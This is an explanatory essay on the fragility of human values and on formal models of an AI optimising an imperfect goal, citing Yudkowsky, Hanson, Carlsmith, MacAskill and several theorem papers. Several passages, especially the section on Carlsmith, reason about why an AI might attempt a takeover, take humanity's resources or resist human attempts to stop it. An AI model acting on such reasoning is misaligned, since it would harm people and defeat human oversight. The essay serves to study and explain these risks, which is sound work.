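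Each replay feels exactly as good as the first. Someone who thinks only feelings matter, and that a good experience counts just as much when duplicated a trillion times, would consider this future splendid. The example works only for people who think a second copy adds much less than the first. Many people do, but that is a substantial ethical view, and some who hold it would still rate a universe of perfect repeated moments well above a universe of paperclips.

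### No contact with reality

In another of Yudkowsky's examples, the mind knows which feelings people most enjoy but not that those feelings are supposed to be about something. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. It also constantly feels a sense of novelty, though nothing new is happening. Yudkowsky compares this mind to an experience machine, the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary device that gives its users any experiences they like while they float in a tank.

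An AI would end up here because the feeling of discovery is easier to produce than a real discovery, which takes years of work and may not come at all. The feeling requires only the right brain state, so an AI that valued only the feeling would regard the years of work as waste. An AI that valued both would do the work anyway, and Yudkowsky says the result would then be a good future.

He also considers the reverse, a mind that makes genuine discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys the discoveries. He admits he doesn't know whether this is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

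The reality example probably divides people more than the boredom one. Carlsmith reports that a decent number of people, including various friends, are fine with experience machines or with endlessly repeating the best experience. If they would still think so after careful reflection, their values are among those Yudkowsky expects to ruin the future.

### Pleasure alone

*Losing the Future* describes galaxies full of tiny happy brains, a case that removes far more than one value because the AI keeps only the preference for happiness. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the AI wouldn't get tired of this outcome and try something better, because it would have no reason to share our boredom.

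They call this future a tragedy *relative to* the richer one people could have had. That is a weaker judgement than calling it worthless, and easier to defend, because even someone who thinks pleasure is only one good among many can accept that an enormous amount of it is worth something.

None of the near misses implies much about what would happen to the people now alive, because two AIs could both fall far short of the best future while one killed everybody and the other killed nobody. A mind with nearly all of human morality would presumably share our objections to killing, so it might leave eight billion people to live as they please and run its one perfect experience everywhere else. The pleasure-only AI, without those objections, would turn people into hedonium.

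### Would curiosity survive because it is useful?

A natural objection is that boredom and curiosity are useful to any agent, not just humans. An agent that never tried anything new would miss information it needed, so a superintelligence would have to keep exploring. Contact with reality is useful too, since an agent with false beliefs will fail at most things.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the same online supplement to their book. They agree that a successful AI must investigate things, but deny that it must enjoy investigating or want to do it for its own sake. It could estimate how useful a piece of information would be and compare that with the effort needed to get it. A strange squawking noise in the bathroom is nearly always worth checking, while a discoloured patch of ground is worth checking if that takes little effort, because such patches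 occasionally hide something valuable. An AI could learn this policy from past cases without feeling curious. Soares makes the same argument more briefly in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*.

An AI that already explores as much as is useful would also have no reason to give itself the feeling of curiosity. Similarly, people open car doors because they want to go somewhere, and hardly anyone wishes for a drug that would make opening them delightful. The drug wouldn't help them get there, and they might keep opening and closing the door instead of leaving.

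Useful exploration differs from the human kind mainly in that it ends. The textbook example is a row of levers that give different rewards, with too little time to try them all. The best strategy is to try some of them, work out which gives the best reward, and then pull that one until time runs out. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and controls a billion galaxies. It spends a million years and one galaxy trying every plausible recipe, never the same one twice. Once the expected improvements are negligible, it turns all the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it has found and eats that for ever.

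If the AI has a billion galaxies, using one more for research reduces its cheesecake by about a billionth. The research is worthwhile if it improves the recipe by more than one part in a billion, so the AI would keep looking long after a human cook had stopped. But recipes can't improve forever, and as the AI uses up its galaxies, there is less cheesecake left for an improvement to apply to. At some point, the next round of research would lose more value than it added.

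The search could still be far larger than everything humanity has studied. A paperclip maximiser would probably have to do a lot of mathematics, physics and engineering, some of which human scientists would love to read. Someone who values knowledge for its own sake could reasonably see some value in that. But the selection would be strange, with much metallurgy and no music or humour, and there might be nobody to appreciate any of it.

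True beliefs would survive in a similarly limited way. An AI that ran a galaxy of experience machines would need accurate beliefs about the power supply, but the minds inside the machines wouldn't need any true beliefs.

So usefulness alone won't preserve human curiosity. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that it could still survive another way. Evolution made exploration enjoyable because it was useful, and humans now want it for its own sake. Training might do something similar to language models. Yudkowsky and Soares think the result is very unlikely to match human curiosity, but that is a prediction about training, which the cheesecake example can't support.

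### Would our own descendants fail the test?

In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), Hanson objects to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He takes the book to argue that we can learn very little from a mind's training about what it will want in new circumstances, just as nobody could have predicted from human evolution that people would invent ice cream and contraception. On his reading, the book concludes that we can't predict what powerful AIs will want, that most of the things they could want would lead them to kill us, and that training is unlikely to produce joyful or valuable states of mind because such states are rare.

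Hanson thinks this argument proves far too much, because nothing in it is specific to AI. Our descendants will also change, through culture and natural selection. We can divide them into a small group, "us", and a much larger group, "them". We can't predict what the larger group will want, and it will be much more powerful, so the same argument implies that it will kill the smaller one. We would then have to prevent any large group of changed descendants from ever existing.

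Some people replied to Hanson that AIs will change faster than humans, or that human desires are less pliable. He answers that cultural change can also be fast, and that culture makes people quite pliable. He also doubts the argument's premises. He thinks that joy is probably common among minds, that past training is some evidence of later behaviour, and that people may have a long time to watch how AIs behave and reward them accordingly.

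In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky replies with an analogy to engines. Most ways of banging iron together don't make a working engine, but skilled engineers can change a car's design without stopping the engine, and can even improve it. Random changes to the blueprint would certainly make the engine fail. He thinks that beings who love fun can similarly create other beings who love fun on purpose, but that "random chaos" won't create them.

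This is a good answer to the objection that fragility rules out all change. People who care about friendship can change a great deal about the future and still check at each step whether friendship is surviving. The answer is less convincing when applied to human history, because nobody designed most cultural change. Values have drifted for thousands of years, and most people today don't think the result is worthless, although they are judging it by the values that the drift produced. Either such drift is less destructive than random changes to an engine, or something about human brains limits it.

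AI training falls between the two sides of the analogy. Developers select for behaviour they like, so their changes aren't random banging, but they have no blueprint showing what each change does to an AI's goals. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree mostly about which of these facts matters more, and the thought experiments about boredom and experience machines don't help decide that question.

### Are people paperclippers to one another?

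Carlsmith extends the same worry to people alive now. The general argument for fragility is that two sets of values can agree in familiar situations but diverge when a powerful agent pushes them to extremes. This argument isn't limited to AIs, because humans' values also differ from one another. Carlsmith therefore asks how many people's values would, by the same reasoning, lead to bad outcomes.

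He borrows an illustration from the writer Scott Alexander. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow strict moral rules all agree that one should give to charity and not steal from the poor. Alexander suggests that utilitarianism taken to the extreme would mean filling the universe with rats on heroin, while religious morality would mean everyone singing hymns for ever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Even people with very similar outlooks can diverge. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering and might be content with an empty universe. Classical utilitarians could also split over slightly different definitions of the best pleasure. Many people also care most about themselves and their families, and two thorough egoists want quite different futures even if their values have the same form.

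One reply is that people would agree if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He also finds it hard to see why the reasons for expecting AIs to reach strange conclusions through reflection wouldn't apply to humans too. Soares describes an AI's mind as a messy pile of parts that could settle in many different ways as it resolves its inner conflicts, which sounds much like a human mind.

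This reasoning becomes absurd if taken far enough. If a good future requires values exactly like mine, I can't trust anyone else with it, or even myself after I've read a book or fallen in love, because my values might have shifted slightly. Carlsmith says explicitly that this isn't Yudkowsky's view, but he thinks Yudkowsky's assumptions lead some way toward it. He thinks avoiding it means either weakening one of those assumptions or adding a claim about how similar people are.

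Carlsmith expects that a great many humans would create a much better future than one full of paperclips if they gained control of everything. If that's right, values can differ somewhat without ruining the future, and we need to know which differences are harmless. Two people who disagree about experience machines still both want somebody to be happy. An AI with no concern for anyone's happiness would differ from them much more than they differ from each other. The values of an AI trained on human writing could differ from ours in harmless or ruinous ways, depending on what it learned.

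He also suggests that the trouble comes partly from imagining a single agent with total power. People have never had identical values, and they live together with the help of laws, incentives and checks on one another's power. But a balance of power among AIs wouldn't be enough. If one AI wants staples and another wants thumbtacks, they might peacefully divide the universe and leave nothing in it that we care about.

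### What we would think of the AI's future, and what it would think of ours

In the later essay *Value fragility and AI takeover*, Carlsmith (2024) defines value fragility as the claim that if any two agents have slightly different values after reflection, a future that one of them optimises very intensely will be worth little to the other. He distinguishes this from the claim that small psychological differences lead to different values after reflection, and he thinks the second claim is probably false. Slightly different versions of one person, for example, might well end up agreeing.

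He also lists exceptions to fragility. An agent that wants at least one paperclip will be happy with a paperclip maximiser's universe, although the maximiser won't be happy with a universe that contains only one. Someone whose main concern is preventing suffering may not mind a universe of paperclips or rocks. If one agent cares even a little about satisfying another's values, the other may get much of what it wants, especially if that takes few resources.

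The paperclip example may also make fragility seem more obvious than it is. Paperclips are far from human values, so even mild optimisation for them produces almost nothing we want. Carlsmith instead considers an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has a slightly odd idea of what those words mean. It might behave as intended almost everywhere and diverge only when it had extreme power over unfamiliar situations. A superintelligence also might not use its power in such an extreme way, because it might not be maximising anything, or might get 99% of what it wants from a small amount of resources.

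Carlsmith then distinguishes two ways to use fragility in the argument about AI. Yudkowsky originally used it to predict how good the future would be after a takeover. It could also help explain why an AI would attempt a takeover.

If an AI could take over very easily, the fragility of human values explains little about why it would. Like the milk AI when it is sure to win, it might take over just to get the last 1% of what it wants. Even an AI with perfect values could take over, in a sense, though benevolently. Yudkowsky describes one possible solution to alignment as an AI that wants exactly what people would want on reflection and runs the galaxies without accepting human attempts to stop it.

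Fragility matters more to the motive when the AI might fail, because small differences in values could make the other side's future worthless to the AI as well as to humans. If humans would use the galaxies for things worthless to the AI, it has as little to lose as the paperclip maximiser that would accept any odds of success above 1%. Humans and AIs would then be fighting over everything that either values, even if their values are fairly close.

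Several things could make the conflict less severe. The AI might care mainly about the next few years, before humans had done anything extreme. People in a human-run future might keep doing different things, some of which the AI liked. People could also credibly promise AIs a share of what the AIs want. Carlsmith admits that it's somewhat strange to imagine AIs reasoning about value fragility, but if the claim is true, a sufficiently intelligent AI should notice it.

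In a comment on that essay, Matthew Barnett compares humanity to one selfish person among billions who don't share that person's values. The others could easily take all of that person's property, but they usually don't, because of laws, moral norms and respect for other people. Barnett hopes misaligned AIs will treat humans similarly. The comparison offers more hope for people now alive than for the long-run future, since one person's savings are a very small part of the economy. It also relies on AIs having something like those norms, or some other reason to follow them.

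### How narrow is the target?

In *No Easy Eutopia* (Forethought, 2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill reach a conclusion related to Yudkowsky's without assuming that AIs take over. They ask what share of the futures in which civilisation survives would come close to the best one. They define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A "mostly-great" future has at least half of its value, and a "eutopia" has at least 90%. They measure value by gambles, with extinction at zero. A future is worth less than half of eutopia if a coin toss between eutopia and extinction would be better than that future for certain.

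Moorhouse and MacAskill test the idea on what they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion happy people live on Earth or beyond it, free to do almost anything that doesn't hurt others. War has ended, nature is recovering and animals suffer very little. Most people would be thrilled with this future, but Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that it could still fall far short of the best feasible one, and that the people living in it might not notice. It might be billions of times smaller than it could have been. If it contains digital minds, people might treat them as property. People might also be wrong about what makes a life go well. They might spend vast resources on knowledge and friendship when only bliss matters, or fill the future with bliss when knowledge and friendship matter too. On their account, then, humans could create the pleasure-only future by mistake, even if no AI pushed them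 towards it.

Their toy model is a simple version of Yudkowsky's "single blow." It treats the value of the future as the *product* of several independent factors, each a random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5, but the average value of the future is only about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile about 0.48. One bad factor is enough to ruin a future. If four factors are 0.9 and the fifth is 0.01, their average is 0.72, but their product is less than 0.007.

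The result depends on multiplying the factors. If they were added instead, with each counting for a fifth, the same future would be worth 0.72, and losing one value completely would remove at most 20% of the total. Yudkowsky's examples are persuasive to the extent that human goods multiply. Consciousness seems to work this way, because discoveries and friendships may be worth nothing if nobody experiences them. The case for variety is less clear. Although a happy but repetitive life seems worse than a happy and varied one, many people would hesitate to call it worthless.

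Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue more systematically that most plausible moral views are "fussy", which means they count only a narrow range of futures as mostly great. They estimate that 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on views where value grows in proportion to resources, a perfect civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. A mostly great future on these views would also have to put its resources to very specific uses, since the best uses are probably far better than typical ones.

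Other views put a ceiling on how much good the future can contain, but many of them add up good and bad things separately. On a natural version, using just one part in 10<sup>22</sup> of the resources for bad things could keep a vast civilisation from being mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill find a view on which a flawed future could more easily be mostly great. It puts a low ceiling on the difference humanity can make and applies that ceiling to the good minus the bad. They consider this view implausible, partly because a tiny change in the balance of good and bad could move the future from no better than extinction to eutopia.

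They concede that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious. It implies that a gamble with a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction would be better than a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem wonderful. Someone who would choose a guaranteed common-sense utopia over that gamble has a reason to doubt the moral views that recommend the gamble.

A future can fall far short of the best and still contain much of worth. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value could contain more joy, freedom and discovery than all of human history so far. Yudkowsky's paperclip universe contains none, and a scale that puts both futures near zero hides that difference.

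People may still be likely to hit a narrow target if they aim for it. In the sequel, *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse note that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are common because people set out to build them. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about engines, but MacAskill and Moorhouse apply theirs to human civilisation as a whole. People might converge on good values, or trade so that each group gets most of what it wants.

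If people would usually fall far short of the best feasible future too, an AI takeover would destroy less long-run value than a comparison with that future might suggest. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example in which we have an 80% chance of avoiding a near-worthless future, and the futures that avoid it average 10% of the best feasible value. Removing every risk of a near-worthless future, including takeover by a paperclip maximiser, would then raise the expected value from 8% to 10%. Leaving that risk unchanged but making every other future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain 36 times as large. These numbers are only illustrative, and they cover only the long-run future. The deaths of eight billion people would be just as bad for those people whatever their descendants might have achieved.

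## Mathematical models of optimising an incomplete goal

How much worse a future is without one of the things people value depends on how those things combine. Suppose an AI has nine units of resources to divide among three goods that people care about equally, say friendship, knowledge and pleasure. If the value of the result is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, the best split is three units each, which gives 5.20. If the value is the product of the amounts, equal shares are again best and give 27.

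An AI that values only two of the goods will put 4.5 units into each and nothing into the third. An AI indifferent to all three will spend the nine units on something else.

| Goods the AI values | Units each good gets | Value as a sum of square roots | Value as a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3, 3, 3 | 5.20 | 27 |
| Two | 4.5, 4.5, 0 | 4.24 | 0 |
| None | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both AIs that value some of the goods use every unit on things people want. But leaving out one good removes 18% of the value to people under the first formula and all of it under the second. If value were the sum of the amounts, leaving out a good would not reduce it, since the total would be nine either way.

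As in Moorhouse and MacAskill's toy model, the harm done by a near miss depends on whether goods multiply or add, which is an ethical question. Consciousness may well multiply the value of other goods, whereas music seems to add to the total. This choice makes no difference for a wholly indifferent AI, which scores zero under both formulas unless it produces one of the goods as a means to something else.

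### Goodhart's law

The example assumes that the AI gives nothing to a good it doesn't value. One reason to expect this is Goodhart's law, the rule of thumb that a measure stops being a reliable guide once someone starts aiming at it. *Why Agent Foundations?* illustrates the law with a story about a Soviet nail factory. Planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails it made, and within a few years it was making huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. When they switched to rewarding total weight, the factory made nails like lumps of steel.

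John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that whenever a complex system optimises an imperfect proxy for a goal, there is pressure for the proxy to diverge from the goal. They argue that this happens in governments, markets, biological evolution and AI. For example, the number of nails a factory made was presumably a reasonable guide to its usefulness before anyone was paid for it. The number became a worse guide when the factory looked for the cheapest way to raise it.

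Goodhart's law doesn't specify how far a measure will diverge from the goal it stands for. The Soviet factory still made nails of a sort, and the planners could change the target. Several researchers have built mathematical models of when pursuing an imperfect goal leads to much worse results than this.

### Leaving something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) represent the world as a list of numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. More of any attribute is better, other things equal. The attributes draw on limited resources, so once those resources are used up, increasing one attribute requires decreasing another. Each attribute also has a minimum level.

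A person can change this world only through a robot. The person gives the robot a proxy, a goal that rises with some of the attributes but omits at least one. The robot then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume almost nothing about which steps it takes.

Their example is a system that recommends content to users of an online platform. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Each is measured by a number, and the total value is the sum of the four numbers. Their squares can't add up to more than 100. Since diversity and well-being are hard to measure, the designers tell the system to raise only revenue and engagement.

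Suppose revenue and engagement both start at 1 and the other two attributes start at 7, for a total of 16, and nothing can fall below zero. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to a maximum of 20, when all four attributes are at 5. The system continues past this point because revenue and engagement can still rise. It stops when they are both at 7.07 and the other two are at zero, for a total of 14.1. Designers who checked only in the early stages would have seen steady improvement.

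The first theorem is that if the robot settles into a final state, every attribute missing from its goal is at its minimum. If one of those attributes were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its goal, and score higher, so it would not have finished optimising.

The theorem makes precise the claim that an indifferent AI would take the resources people need to live. If the AI's goal omits the number of people alive, the floor for that attribute is zero people. The theorem applies even if keeping everyone alive would use very little of the AI's resources, as long as it uses some. It doesn't cover an AI that cares slightly about people, because the attribute is then in the AI's goal, although with a very small weight.

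People might still live quite comfortably with an attribute at its minimum, so reaching that minimum isn't necessarily a disaster. The second theorem concerns how bad the result can get, and it needs two conditions.

The first condition is a property that mathematicians call compactness. For any level of value, however low, the states of the world that resources allow and that reach this level must all lie within a limited region, so a state far enough away in any direction is either impossible or worse than that level. Diminishing returns are typically enough to ensure this, because the more of an attribute the world already has, the less value another unit adds for the resources it takes. The second condition is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. If both conditions hold, optimising any incomplete goal eventually takes the world below any given level of value. Zhuang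 and Hadfield-Menell also prove that this guarantee fails without compactness.

### Neth's objections

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) accepts the first theorem but thinks the second gives the wrong account of when optimising a proxy does harm. One of his examples has two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y). Value is x + y, neither attribute can be negative, and limited resources keep 2<sup>x</sup> + 2<sup>y</sup> at or below 20. The best possible world has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An AI that ignores beauty ends up with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty.

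Whether that is a loss depends on the starting point. A world that started with 3 of each has fallen from a total of 6 to 4.25. A world that started with 2 of each has risen slightly, from 4 to 4.25, even though it has lost all its beauty. The compactness condition holds in both cases. The second world improves because beauty can't fall below zero, whereas the theorem covers only cases where some omitted attribute can fall far enough to outweigh every gain.

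Neth also points out that compactness excludes any scale of value with a lower limit, and that optimising a proxy can do harm on such scales too. This matters for Yudkowsky's claim that a universe of paperclips would be worth almost nothing. "Almost nothing" is naturally read as a score near zero, and most people would probably agree that such a universe isn't infinitely bad, so a theorem about value falling without limit doesn't quite apply to his claim.

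In place of compactness, Neth proposes a condition he calls Actual Balance. It holds when some attribute missing from the goal is above its floor today, and every achievable world in which that attribute is at its floor is worse than today's. Under this condition, fully optimising the goal will leave the world worse than it is now. One of his examples is a university department that rewards its members for the number of papers they publish. The department might gain from publishing more papers of slightly less significance, but no number of papers would make up for having no significance at all.

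Consciousness would meet this condition for nearly anyone, since few people would give it up completely for any amount of something else. It is less clear whether variety would meet it, and Yudkowsky's thought experiment about boredom provoked the same disagreement. The condition also supports a weaker conclusion than the one in dispute, because a world worse than today's could still contain a great deal of value. Neth's result does not establish how much worse the world would be or how long the decline would take.

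His most important criticism for the debate about AI is that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study only proxies that leave out attributes. He describes two other kinds. A proxy might measure something different that usually goes along with what people want. Or it might include every attribute but combine them too simply, for example by counting two attributes equally when one matters much more.

The model covers a wholly indifferent AI as well as one whose goal is nearly right. As Neth observes, the proof of the first theorem doesn't require people to care about the things in the robot's goal. If the robot's goal is paperclips, which people don't value for their own sake, the theorem still implies that everything people do value, provided it uses resources, falls to its minimum. The model doesn't cover a goal that includes every attribute but in the wrong proportions. This gap is serious because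 an AI that learned from an enormous amount of human writing might well learn something about everything people care about but get the proportions wrong.

### Errors that a test would allow

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) begins with researchers who train an AI, make sure that its values are close to human values by some standard, and then release it to optimise the world. The paper asks whether an AI could meet the standard and still ruin everything.

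In Cross and colleagues' model, each possible state of the world has a human score and an AI score. Optimising power is a number that starts at zero, where the AI has no effect on which state comes about. As it grows, the probability shifts towards the states that the AI scores highest, and in the limit the AI is certain to bring about a state at or very near the top of its own scale. Cross and colleagues call the AI's scores *catastrophic* if, in that limit, the expected human score falls to the lowest that any state has, whatever the starting probabilities and whichever method of optimising the AI uses. In a partial version, scores are catastrophic to a given level if the expected human score ends up at or below that level.

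"Lowest" means lowest among the states in the model, which need not be a catastrophe. Their first example is a railway junction where an AI controls two switches, each of which can send a train straight or make it turn. People most want both trains to go straight. A turn slows a train down, and if both trains turn, they crash.

| Trains | Human score | AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
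| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The AI agrees with people about three of the four states, but a powerful optimiser with these scores will always crash the trains, because that is the state it scores highest. Its agreement about the other three makes no difference to the outcome.

The general result for a finite number of states is just as strict. If people don't score any state as perfect (a 1 on a scale from 0 to 1), a single error is enough for catastrophe, so the researchers would have to rule out every error. Two switches have four settings, but twenty have more than a million, and a wrong score for just one of those could lead to catastrophe.

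The result changes if people regard some states as perfect. The AI can't score anything above 1, so as long as it agrees with people that one of those states is perfect, some ways of optimising would lead it there, and its scores don't count as catastrophic. To be catastrophic, it has to misjudge every perfect state and also overrate a terrible one. If 300 states in 1,000 are perfect, this takes at least 301 errors. (The exact result assumes that people use at least three different scores.)

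This protection comes partly from the strict definition, so it is less reassuring than it sounds for anyone who believes that a wide range of futures would be about equally wonderful. Suppose the AI correctly gives all 300 perfect states a 1 but mistakenly gives one terrible state a 1 as well. It is then indifferent among 301 states and might choose the terrible one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that scores that aren't catastrophic by their definition can still lead to bad results under some ways of optimising.

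### The thin spike

The second model replaces the list of states with a continuous range. For example, a state could be a long list of numbers giving the position of every atom in a box. Scores vary smoothly too, so neighbouring states get similar scores. The researchers can guarantee that the AI's scores rarely differ much from human scores. They choose how large a difference to tolerate and how often a larger one may occur. Both limits can be as small as they like, but not zero. Cross and colleagues prove that some catastrophic set of scores will always stay within both limits.

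The proof constructs the AI's scores from the human scores. It first lowers the highest scores slightly, by less than the tolerated difference, so that no ordinary state gets a full 1. It then adds a spike at the state people score lowest, where the AI's score rises steeply to 1 and returns to normal a very short distance away. A second spike, which goes down to 0 at another state, keeps the two scales comparable. The AI's scores differ from the human scores by more than the tolerated amount only inside the spikes, which can be made thin enough for such disagreements to be as rare as the standard requires. An AI with enough optimising power will nevertheless end up at the tip of the upward spike, in the state people score lowest.

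Suppose the spikes together take up a millionth of the possible states, and the researchers test a thousand states at random. They have about one chance in a thousand of landing on a spike. But an AI that searches for the highest score it can find will go straight to a spike.

The one partial exception is when people have a single worst state and the researchers always check exactly that state. No set of scores that passes their checks can then be fully catastrophic, but an AI's scores could still spike right beside that state, where things are almost as bad.

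### The right values in the wrong proportions

The third model covers the kind of proxy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell left out. The AI cares about every attribute that people care about and always prefers more of each. It differs from people only in how much of one attribute it would trade for another.

Such an AI will always end up on the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can be increased without reducing another. The theorem is that at least one AI of this kind will end up at or below a given level of value by human standards if and only if some point on the frontier is that bad. Cross and colleagues assume that no attribute can grow or shrink without limit. They illustrate the theorem with an AI that runs a restaurant and cares about the number of meals it serves and how satisfied the customers are. One point on the frontier has the largest possible number of meals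 and no satisfaction, and some AI that values satisfaction would still choose it.

How much value people lose from a given mistake in an AI's goal depends largely on the shape of the frontier of possible outcomes. Cross and colleagues mention a case where people count one attribute double and the AI counts the other double. If the two attributes share a budget of ten units, people would put everything into the first and get a value of 20. The AI puts everything into the second, which is worth only half as much to people. If instead the squares of the two amounts can add up to at most 100, each further unit of one attribute requires giving up more of the other. The AI then chooses a mixture worth 17.9 to people, out of a possible 22.4, so they lose only 20%.

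This makes total catastrophe much harder to get than in the other two models. Total catastrophe requires a state on the frontier that isn't better in every respect than any other possible state. Cross and colleagues describe this as possible but not very natural. Partial catastrophes are easier to find.

A variant of the nine-unit example suggests that giving a good too little weight can be much less harmful than giving it none. Suppose the AI gives friendship a tenth of its proper weight. If value is a sum of square roots, and the AI multiplies the friendship term by 0.1, people get 4.44 out of 5.20, or about 86%. If value is a product, and the AI raises the amount of friendship to the power 0.1 before multiplying, it gives friendship 0.43 units and people get 7.9 out of 27. That is a serious loss, but an AI that ignored friendship would have left nothing. When value is a product, what remains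 shrinks towards zero as the weight does, so an AI that gave something essential a billionth of its proper weight would leave people almost nothing.

### A catastrophic goal exists. Is it likely?

Cross and colleagues acknowledge that none of this implies that training will probably produce such an AI. They proved that catastrophic proxies exist, but they call the one with the thin spike "not particularly natural". They would expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned with people if the AI had to meet a strict standard.

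It is easy to underrate the gap between showing that a harmful program is possible and showing that a particular program is likely to cause harm. A possible program could do your accounts perfectly until 2031 and then delete them, but that is no reason to suspect the accounting program you have just bought.

However, optimisation makes some unlikely errors matter more. An ordinary user may never meet the one case in which a program fails, but an AI that looks for its highest-scoring state will find an error that makes a terrible state look best. The risk therefore depends on whether training leaves at least one such error. Suppose, for illustration, that there are a million terrible states and each has one chance in 100,000 of getting the top score by mistake. The average number of errors is then ten, but the chance of at least one depends on how the errors are related. If they are independent,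 at least one is almost certain to occur (about 99.995%). If they all come from a single misunderstanding that the AI either has or doesn't have, the chance could be as low as one in 100,000.

A claim about likelihood therefore needs a probability distribution over the values that training might produce, including how errors in different situations are related. Cross and colleagues suggest starting from simplicity, since there is some evidence that machine learning favours simple functions. This bias might make spikes less likely, because a spike in an arbitrary place makes a set of values more complicated. But it might also favour values simpler than human ones, such as values that leave out boredom or include only happiness.

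The usual measure of how simple something is is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, which depends on the programming language. By choosing a suitable language, one can make the probability of any particular set of values as high or as low as one likes. A useful result would therefore have to assume which "language" training in effect uses, and nobody has established an assumption that would settle the question.

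### A model with probabilities

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) goes further by assuming a distribution. It studies AIs whose goals are entirely about outcomes, and examines how much information about human preferences such a goal must contain to be safe.

Marklund and colleagues compare two AIs. The first acts without knowing anything about the world or what people want, like a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network, which would fall over and lie there. It is useless but harmless, and things stay roughly as they are. The second is a superintelligent robot that understands the world perfectly and pursues a random goal. On their account, its competence makes it dangerous, because it would do everything in its power to rearrange the world, possibly into a form unlike anything we know. They assume that the second robot typically produces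 a value near zero, while the first does much better, and they define a catastrophe as performance below some threshold between the two.

Their main theorem is that a safe goal must contain at least D/a bits of information. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above what a random goal would achieve. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over the ways the world might be, that a capable AI could bring it about if it tried, and a is the highest of these chances. The theorem divides by a because any single good outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the goal has to cover many alternatives.

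Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, a random goal would get about 0.001, and a is one in a million. D is then about 4 bits, and the minimum is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. That is less than many phone photos, and far less than the text developers use to train a language model.

Marklund and colleagues' figures are much larger. They estimate that describing one outcome for a coding agent, including all its future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and that a safe goal might need millions or billions of such descriptions. But identifying an acceptable outcome takes far less information than describing one in full, unless acceptable outcomes are extraordinarily rare. So whether the requirement is impossible to meet depends on how rare acceptable outcomes are, which the theorem takes as an input.

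The other large assumption is that the values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that people like one outcome gives the AI no information about another that is almost identical. Gallow's random desires had the same odd feature. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes fall into groups, with equal values within each group and independent values across groups. They argue that grouping would hardly reduce the requirement, because similar outcomes tend to be possible in the same circumstances.

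Human preferences seem to have more structure than that. Anyone who learns that people don't want arsenic in their water can guess that they don't want cyanide in it either. An AI that generalises like this needs much less information, and may also make fewer but larger mistakes. The theorem is an advance on a proof that bad goals exist, but its probabilities depend on the assumption that preferences have almost no pattern. Experiments are needed to find out how well AIs generalise about what people want.

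It also covers only AIs that pursue a fixed goal about outcomes, which developers set before the AI learns about the world. Today's AI systems mostly don't learn further once in use, and they don't explicitly optimise such a goal, though some researchers worry that they might behave as if they did. Marklund and colleagues leave the question of when such systems are safe to future work.

### Weaker optimisers

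In nearly all of these models, the worst results come only at the end of optimisation. The content recommender did the most good partway through. Marklund and colleagues prove a related general result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under this law, some goal, pursued with some limited amount of optimising power, does better than an AI that knows nothing about human preferences, however little information about those preferences a goal may contain. The proof needs one mild condition, that the policies open to an AI that knows nothing aren't always equally good. This is another existence result, so it doesn't give developers a way to find the right amount of optimising power.

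Even limited power can do harm. Suppose the railway AI starts with all four states equally likely, multiplies each state's probability by e<sup>k × score</sup>, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. This is a standard formula in which k is the AI's optimising power. The trains crash 25% of the time when k is 0, 70% when k is 10, and more than 99% when k is 50. Every increase in power makes a crash more likely because the crash is the state with the highest score.

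Another way to limit an AI is to change how it chooses. In 2016 the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an AI that picks at random from, say, the top 1% of actions instead of taking the best one it can find. Cross and colleagues suggest it as a possible way forward. It could help in the case of the thin spike. If the bad region makes up a millionth of all the options, it makes up at most one ten-thousandth of the top 1%, so a quantilizer would land there no more than once in 10,000 choices on average, while a full optimiser would go there every time.

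The quantilizer also misses the very best options, and its risk would become considerable over many choices. It also depends on most of the options it samples from being safe. If they are, it has an advantage over an AI that accepts any plan with a 99% chance of success, because it would seize the power station only when a plan picked at random from the good ones happened to include that.

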